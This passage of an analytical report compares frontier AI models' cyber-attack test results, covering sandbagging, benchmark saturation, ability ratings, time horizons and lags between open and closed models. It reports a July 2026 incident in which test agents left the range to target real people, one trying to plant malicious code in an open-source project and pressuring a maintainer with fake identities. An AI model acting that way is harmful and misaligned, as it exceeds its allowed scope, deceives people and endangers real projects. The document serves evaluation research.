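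High scores are better evidence against sandbagging than these searches. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's longest puzzles, so sandbagging cannot have lowered its results there. A low score could reflect either sandbagging or a lack of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general point that success establishes a lower bound on a system's ability. The cheating study adds the condition that someone has to check how the model succeeded.

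Evaluation awareness can also raise a score. A model that thinks a network is simulated may attack it more readily than it would attack a real company's network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems Irregular found in its own tests to controls on internet access, and says that the models mainly believed they were in simulated environments when they were not. Their scores could still measure skill accurately, but would overstate how willing the models are to attack targets they know are real.

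### Saturation and false parity

Two models can also appear equal because a test is too easy for both. Suppose model A succeeds in 99% of attempts at short tasks and model B in 95%. In 40 attempts, A will usually fail once or not at all and B will fail about twice, which is too small a difference to show that A is better. But in an attack made up of 20 such tasks, each of which has to succeed on the first try, A would finish 82% of the time (0.99^20) and B only 36% (0.95^20), assuming failures are independent. Models can often recover from a failure, so the real gap might be smaller.

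AISI's puzzles had this problem by the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on the longest puzzles that the error bars on their time horizons extended very far upwards. AISI said the tasks were too short to show how sharply either model's reliability would fall on longer ones. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were equally good, because one may have been far better at longer tasks.

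ExploitBench reached its limit within the year when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so any stronger model can only tie with it. Zero Energy had a similar limitation from its first published results. According to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, so the results separate Sol from the two Astra models but cannot show which Astra model is better.

A test can be saturated even when the top score is well below 100%. If one task in a tier of eight has a fault that makes it unsolvable, no model can score above 87.5%. Two models that both score 87.5% may then seem to share a weakness when they have both reached the highest possible score.

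Evaluators usually respond by building harder tests. Axios reports that Irregular released a new benchmark in June 2026 that includes running code on a remote computer, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. Wiz, a security company, and Vals AI, which tests models, have been developing benchmarks of similar operations. Harder tests can also hide differences between models, because two models of different ability may both score zero.

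Showing that two developers' models are equally capable requires tasks that both models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. The tasks should also give different scores to other models known to differ in ability. If a test gives the same score to a model and its much weaker predecessor, a tie between two rivals is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

### Changed conditions after July 2026

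Scores from different dates are comparable only if the test has stayed the same. AISI's cyber tests changed after an incident in late July 2026, which happened during an exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

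The test's design was partly responsible. Agents had open internet access, and some prompts misled them into thinking they could not solve the task within its intended scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. But in some runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

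During the pause in its riskiest cyber tests, AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in progress, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Less internet access will probably lower scores. Irregular argues that some attack scenarios become unrealistic without controlled access, since real attackers use the internet. Monitoring that blocks an action could also stop a run that would have succeeded. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by its intended route, which should raise scores by removing impossible tasks.

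Some older models would have to be run again under the new conditions to show how far these effects cancel out. The December test partly does this, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same network as the two newer OpenAI models. The difference between Sol and the Astra models therefore does not depend on how AISI ran its tests in the spring. Comparing Astra's December results with Mythos Preview's April results does depend on the spring test conditions, and those two models also attempted different networks.

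Older closed models may become unavailable for such retests because developers can withdraw them. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, which makes these models useful for linking old and new results even when they are not among the strongest.

Some results may be missing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI's models were not missing from its results for long. If one developer submits its newest model and another does not, the first will appear to be pulling ahead in the published results even if it is not.

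### Simulated networks and real ones

A pass rate on a cyber range does not measure a model's chance of succeeding against a real organisation. AISI concluded from the April test of Mythos Preview only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test range, The Last Ones, is undefended.

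Even modest defences could make a large difference to a long attack. If a model completes 60% of its attempts at a 32-step attack with no defenders, it would complete only about 23% (0.6 × 0.97^32) if each step carried a 3% chance that defenders would notice and stop it. The 3% is invented, and in practice some steps would be much easier to detect than others. A model might also learn to avoid detection if setting off alarms had consequences, but it has no reason to do so in a test without such consequences.

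Other differences make real attacks easier. A criminal can try thousands of organisations and needs only one to be careless, and a person can step in when the model gets stuck. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a score supports statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability carries over to a different setting. A pass rate of 60% could therefore overstate the model's chance of success against a bank with a full security team and understate it against a small firm whose software is years out of date.

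AISI has been making its tests more realistic. Success on Zero Energy is better evidence about real networks than success on The Last Ones, because Zero Energy has stronger controls. AISI also plans to add ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, and to track how AI performs when people use it to look for weaknesses in real systems.

The July incident provided some accidental evidence about real targets. The most serious attempts failed. One failed because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI said that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents in them had not been told to attack anyone outside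 the range.

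## How scores are turned into comparisons between models

A pass rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model solved 97% of the problems on a test of advanced high-school mathematics and 32% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security challenges. The mathematics problems were easier for current models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, which did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, solved 90% of them. The two pass rates therefore don't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is three times as good at mathematics as at hacking.

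The same problem arises between tiers, since a model that solves 60% of AISI's expert-level tasks is far stronger than one that solves 60% of its apprentice tasks. Evaluators also drop tests that have become too easy, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have no tasks in common. The same model's score can also vary on an unchanged test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly scored it at 24% about two weeks later.

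The same percentage-point gap can also mean different things at different points on the scale. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3 points on another mathematics test (98.7% to 95.7%) and by 38.5 points on the security puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond (70.5% to 32%). The gaps are much more alike when measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's odds were about 3.4 times DeepSeek's on the mathematics test and 5.1 times on the security puzzles. The mathematics gap could easily be luck, though, since it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 58 problems.

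To compare models across different tests, evaluators convert results into points of ability, hours of human work or months behind the leading models.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to score exams in which students may answer different questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

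p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Only the difference between them affects the result, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. If two models each solve half the tasks they attempt, the one that attempted harder tasks gets the higher ability.

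CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success, as in the Elo ratings of chess players:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 1, or 99%. Each 400-point step multiplies the odds by ten, but the first adds 41 percentage points to the probability and the second adds only 8.

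In May 2026 CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.4 mini a 43% chance of success, Opus 4.6 76% and GPT-5.5 93%.

The method can rate models that attempted different tasks, if enough of the tasks overlap. CAISI had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles, so it used the fitted curve to estimate the model's score on the full set. CAISI also keeps results from older benchmarks in the calculation so that models from different years share a scale.

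This flexibility depends on the strong assumption that one number describes a model's ability on every task. If one model has a higher rating than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every task in the suite. CAISI's cyber results do not fit this well. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench but trailed it by 65.6% to 70.5% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The CTF-Archive-Diamond gap is small enough to be chance, but a single rating for each model would be unlikely to produce both results. More elaborate versions of the theory give each model several abilities. CAISI chose the single-ability version because it is easy to use and predicts results well, but a model that stood alone in writing exploits could still get an ordinary rating.

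Ratings also depend on how the evaluator weights the tests. In its May ratings, CAISI gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Cyber security therefore made up a fifth of the rating, the same share as mathematics, where the leading models barely differ. CAISI's July assessment added a separate rating for cyber security alone.

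Kimi K3's cyber rating has a wider confidence interval than the others because UK AISI and CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone. On pass-or-fail tasks, each attempt adds p × (1 − p) to the information about a model's ability, where p is its chance of success. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 41 tasks, the standard error is 0.31 on the original scale, or 54 of CAISI's points. The 95% interval then extends about 106 points either way, compared with about 40 points for 285 such tasks.

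Kimi K3's actual interval will differ from this one because ExploitBench gives partial credit, but the small number of tasks widens it in the same way. The interval also doesn't account for how Kimi K3 would do at other cyber work. All 41 tasks involve exploiting flaws in one browser engine, whereas the other models' ratings also draw on different kinds of puzzles. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at exploits for a model of its general cyber ability, its rating is too low, and repeating ExploitBench would not correct it.

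### Time horizons

A time horizon puts tasks on a scale that people already understand, the time a human expert needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method at METR with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. They adapted it from item response theory, using human time as the difficulty of each task instead of estimating difficulty from the models' own results:

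p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from ten minutes to twenty reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

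The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. The formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its 99% horizon is little more than a minute. With a shallower slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

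The ratio can be larger for newer models. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. AISI mostly reports 80% horizons, while METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, so a reader who compared the two directly could be wrong by a factor of ten even if the tasks were the same.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

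### How fast horizons have grown

To measure progress, evaluators plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Their line implied that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

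METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the measurement in January 2026 with 228 tasks. AISI made its own estimates for cyber security in November 2025 and February 2026, allowing 2.5 million tokens per task.

| Task suite and success level | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original software suite, 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| METR's enlarged suite, 50% | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
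| METR's enlarged suite, 50% | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, 50% and 80% | Estimate from November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |

Horizons that double every 8 months grow 2.8-fold in a year, while those that double every 4.7 months grow nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model puts AISI's later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on one unusual model. Including Mythos Preview shortens AISI's estimate for METR's software tasks only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.

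The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. METR's enlarged suite gives 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024. AISI's February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. If AISI's November estimate also covered earlier models, some of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 months comes from the change of period.

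The choice of tasks matters too, because improving a test can raise the measured rate of progress even when the models haven't changed. For models since 2023, METR's original suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and its enlarged suite gave 131. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

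METR published its latest figures in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no easily checked answer, so the week-long figure does not apply to every kind of professional work.

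The new suite includes much longer tasks, which METR needed by then. When it published a result for an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using.

### Why the trend is more certain than any one horizon

If every human time in a suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Because errors that affect all models equally don't change the trend, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of their trend line than in any model's position on it.

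*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The trend could also be biased if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, because METR would then have underestimated the difficulty of the tasks that separate the newest models.

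The choice of curve adds another error, and can cause better results to produce a lower estimate. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, including the few it had failed. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The failures had been flattening the curve, and without them it could drop more steeply at the long end. Opus 4.6 could therefore gain or lose ground against a rival depending on which success level is used to compare them.

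A handful of tasks can also change the result. Removing METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a horizon 50% longer than a competitor's is weak evidence of a lead.

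### Why AISI could barely place two models

The curve can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model solves some tasks and fails others, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost never failed on AISI's six longest puzzles.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the six puzzles takes an expert 12 hours, that a model attempts each one five times, and that its slope is 1. If its 80% horizon were 12 hours, its chance of succeeding in all 30 attempts would be 0.1%. With a horizon of 100 hours the chance would be 41%, and with 1,000 hours it would be 91%. Thirty successes would therefore almost rule out a 12-hour horizon, but they would do little to distinguish 100 hours from 1,000, because they are only about twice as likely under the longer horizon.

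The real curve also has to fit any failures on shorter puzzles, which lower the central estimate, but the upper limit stays very high. AISI could conclude that both models had beaten its earlier trend, but not by how much. Item response theory has the same weakness, because p × (1 − p) approaches zero as p, the model's chance of success, approaches 1, so further easy tasks add almost no information.

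### Lag in months

To measure a lag, an evaluator matches a newly released model to the earliest leading model that scored at least as well. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) applied this rule to Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and had a lag of 3.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached that score.

The best closed model on the index at that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag in months doesn't measure that nine-point gap. An open model that trails by three months could be slightly behind in score if the leading closed model has barely improved since, or far behind if it has just made a large jump.

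Published lags for the same model vary widely. The model in brackets is the earlier one that it matched.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| AISI's range The Last Ones | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI's overall rating | About 8 months (GPT-5) | About 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
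| CAISI's cyber rating | No separate figure | About 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| Artificial Analysis index, as read by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |

Chance variation between attempts explains little of this spread. CAISI's 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro was plus or minus 28 points. GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 460 points higher. GPT-5, which performed similarly to DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months older than GPT-5.5, so the leading American models had gained nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points corresponds to about half a month of progress.

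The choice of tasks explains more. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead on three mathematics tests, and one point behind on graduate-level science questions. It was far behind on abstract reasoning puzzles (46% against 63%), rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60% on PortBench), and security puzzles (32% against 46%). A suite with more mathematics and science questions would have given a shorter lag. Longer tasks seem to increase the lag, since AISI found both open models further behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range, than on its puzzles, though it treated that comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

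Some of CAISI's tests are also private. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's suite, which includes PortBench and a set of reasoning puzzles that few outsiders have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

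Leaked answers or training aimed at well-known tests could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also well behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and was only five months behind on AISI's puzzles, which are private. The kind of work probably matters at least as much as whether a developer could have seen the questions.

The reference model adds another source of error because leading models are released at intervals. GPT-5 came out about three months before Opus 4.5, so a modest difference in scores could change the measured lag from eight months to five. Evaluators also define a match differently. The rule yaroslavvb used requires an equal or higher score, while AISI looks for comparable performance, which involves some judgement.

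Token budgets may contribute, since AISI, CAISI and Artificial Analysis run their tests differently. CAISI notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budget. Lower scores need not change the lag if the setup lowers every model's score equally. AISI's matches stayed the same with a larger budget, which suggests budgets matter little here.

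A lag can also depend on which release date the evaluator counts. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. The model performed comparably on three new cyber ranges to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The lag is four months for someone who uses Moonshot's service, but five for an attacker who needs a copy without safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

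Even an accurate lag shows only the shortest wait between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, because the lag is measured from the most advanced closed model that the new open model has just matched. Suppose closed models could first carry out some attack in December, and no open model could do it until GLM-5.2 arrived in June. Defenders would have had six months to prepare for that attack, even though GLM-5.2's lag on AISI's puzzles was four months.

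### Whether the gap is narrowing or widening

In July 2026, AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but this finding covered only cyber ability. The older range comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, and the newer range comes from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ranges overlap, and DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones falls outside the newer range. The narrowing is better supported for the puzzles, where the two lags, four and five months, are both shorter than the older range.

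In May 2026, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reached the opposite conclusion, describing CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence of a widening gap. CAISI had compared the best American and Chinese models in five domains and charted the leading models' ratings over time, with a trend line for each country. In the text, however, CAISI said that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, and did not say that the lead was growing.

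A gap between models can widen in points while staying the same in months. If the leaders gain 30 points a month, a rival eight months behind is 240 points behind. If the leaders speed up to 60 points a month and the rival stays eight months behind, the gap grows to 480 points. Such acceleration cannot fully reconcile CAISI's chart with its text, because the chart's trend lines are straight. If two straight lines spread apart as they rise, the lag in months grows too, so a single figure of eight months can only be an average.

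The Decoder contrasted CAISI's chart with the Artificial Analysis index, on which it found a fairly steady gap between the two countries. On the same index, yaroslavvb found that open models' lag behind closed ones had shrunk from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Both findings can be right, because a model that stays ten points behind an accelerating leader is fewer and fewer months behind it. The two comparisons also group models differently, since American companies release some open-weight models. Raschka's figures for December 2026 include one, Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days behind.

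The Decoder also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI had committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which left it less room to pick tests that favoured American models. A suite can still be unrepresentative even if nobody deliberately biased it, and weighting the five domains differently would have changed the lag.

Two months after the May evaluation, CAISI's method matched GLM-5.2 to a model about six months older. That lag is shorter than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which is evidence against a steadily widening gap, but two models are too few to establish a trend. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026, because AISI compared them on the same kind of task in both years.

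The gap between open and closed models does not seem to have kept narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, where the closed leaders were six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the one in AISI's puzzle results, but the two come from different tests, so the difference does not show that open models have lost ground. By December AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

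## What the tests show across closed models from different developers

Anthropic led AISI's published cyber results in April 2026, and OpenAI led in December. The tests changed between those dates, so the results do not form a single ranking. Readers can still use them to check three claims people make when they call an ability model-specific: that only one model has it, that one developer leads by some months, and that one model is unusually good at one kind of work.

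### The Last Ones, April to August

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, AISI reported, and finished the range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second on that range. It completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and never finished.

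Three completions against none is weak evidence by itself. If the two models had been equally good, all three successes would have come from the same model about 21% of the time. The step counts make the improvement more convincing because they also include information from failed attempts.

Anthropic therefore had the two best models on the range in April. The four OpenAI models AISI had also tested on it, including GPT-5.4, all completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6. From those results alone, one could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had found something OpenAI lacked.

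That conclusion lasted a few weeks, until AISI reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, but that difference could be due to chance. On AISI's six longest puzzles, the two models differed only in that GPT-5.5 needed a larger token budget for one of them.

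In June, the newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still the only model to have completed Cooling Tower. Epoch AI reported that every other model had failed all ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate close to the checkpoint's measured 30% could still fail ten times in a row.

By August, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed-weight models that could complete The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with April's leading score of 22.

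The two institutes did not name the four models. GPT-5.5 is very probably one of them. The result of 6 out of 10 matches the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had offered that model only to selected partners, so it may not count as publicly released. None of AISI's spring results matches the 7 out of 10.

The only closed models known by name to have finished the range therefore come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The four models could come from four developers, or Anthropic and OpenAI could have made two each. Either way, the ability is no longer limited to one model or one company, but only the first case would show that it is common among leading developers.

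### Writing exploits

Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in writing exploits. Epoch AI argued that people had missed this lead partly because scores were already near the maximum on the first tests used to compare it with GPT-5.5. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym left more room for higher scores. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in the V8 browser engine, the Linux kernel and other programs.

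Both models date from April 2026, but their scores on Epoch AI's index suggest a gap equal to four or five months of progress at the earlier pace, although their intervals overlap. Mythos Preview also leads in CAISI's ExploitBench results, scoring 57.2%, about 16 points ahead.

Other models soon did better than both. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% on ExploitBench in late July. UK AISI and CAISI reported those models as a group, so the figure does not show whether Anthropic had extended its lead or lost it.

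Models only recently began to score above zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyberattacks, which counts only attempts that succeed from start to finish. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0%, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5.

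Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on this test as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Anthropic's lead in the spring therefore came from one line of its models, and a comparison between Opus 4.8 and an OpenAI model could have produced a different winner.

Evidence from companies that used Mythos Preview to find flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a large increase in spending on searching for flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase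 Mythos Preview.

Recognising a flaw in a preselected piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, so AISLE's claim does not show that small models match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Still, none of this evidence shows that Mythos Preview could find kinds of flaws that its rivals could not. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability.

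### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to which computers. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious activity, runs automatically.

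Each run began on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the network but had no login for its Windows systems. The model had to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. This hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts for some logins, so an attacker who has it can take control of the research systems. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal and no internet access.

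AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so nobody knew in advance that a model could succeed there.

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and was about a third of its median time.

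Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would produce twelve successes for one and three failures for the other only once in 455 tests. The success counts don't show which Astra model is better, and each model's count is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%. The newer Astra model typically finished in a little over a third of the time and at about 40% of the cost.

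AISI also observed that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The range itself may partly explain the behaviour, because a model has less need to do original research when the designers have left an easier way in.

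The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely by how much, so the step from one to the other cannot be converted into months of progress.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real target

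A misconfigured router in the range helped the models by letting them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI compared this to starting from "assumed compromise", where an intruder already has a foothold.

This weakens the claim that the models broke into a secure network from outside, though they still had to get from that foothold to the research administrator's account, and real networks contain misconfigurations too. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range, starting some runs outside the network and others from a deliberate foothold.

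Other settings favoured the attacker. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory, because it did not work well with the virtual machines in the range. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.

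Zero Energy's network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. Many real intrusions begin when an employee clicks on a link or reuses a password.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access, so an ordinary customer could not count on the same results. But AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on them.

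Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in its own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. This is compatible with AISI's finding on Zero Energy. AISI calls that network hardened, but it had Credential Guard off and a faulty router, so it was not fully hardened.

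These conditions were the same for all three OpenAI models, so they do not explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. They could still distort a comparison with other developers' models. If AISI corrects the router before it tests a model from Anthropic or Google, that model will face a harder task than the Astra models did. For a fair comparison, AISI would have to keep the original range or rerun the Astra models on the corrected one.

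### A shared advance or a hidden lead

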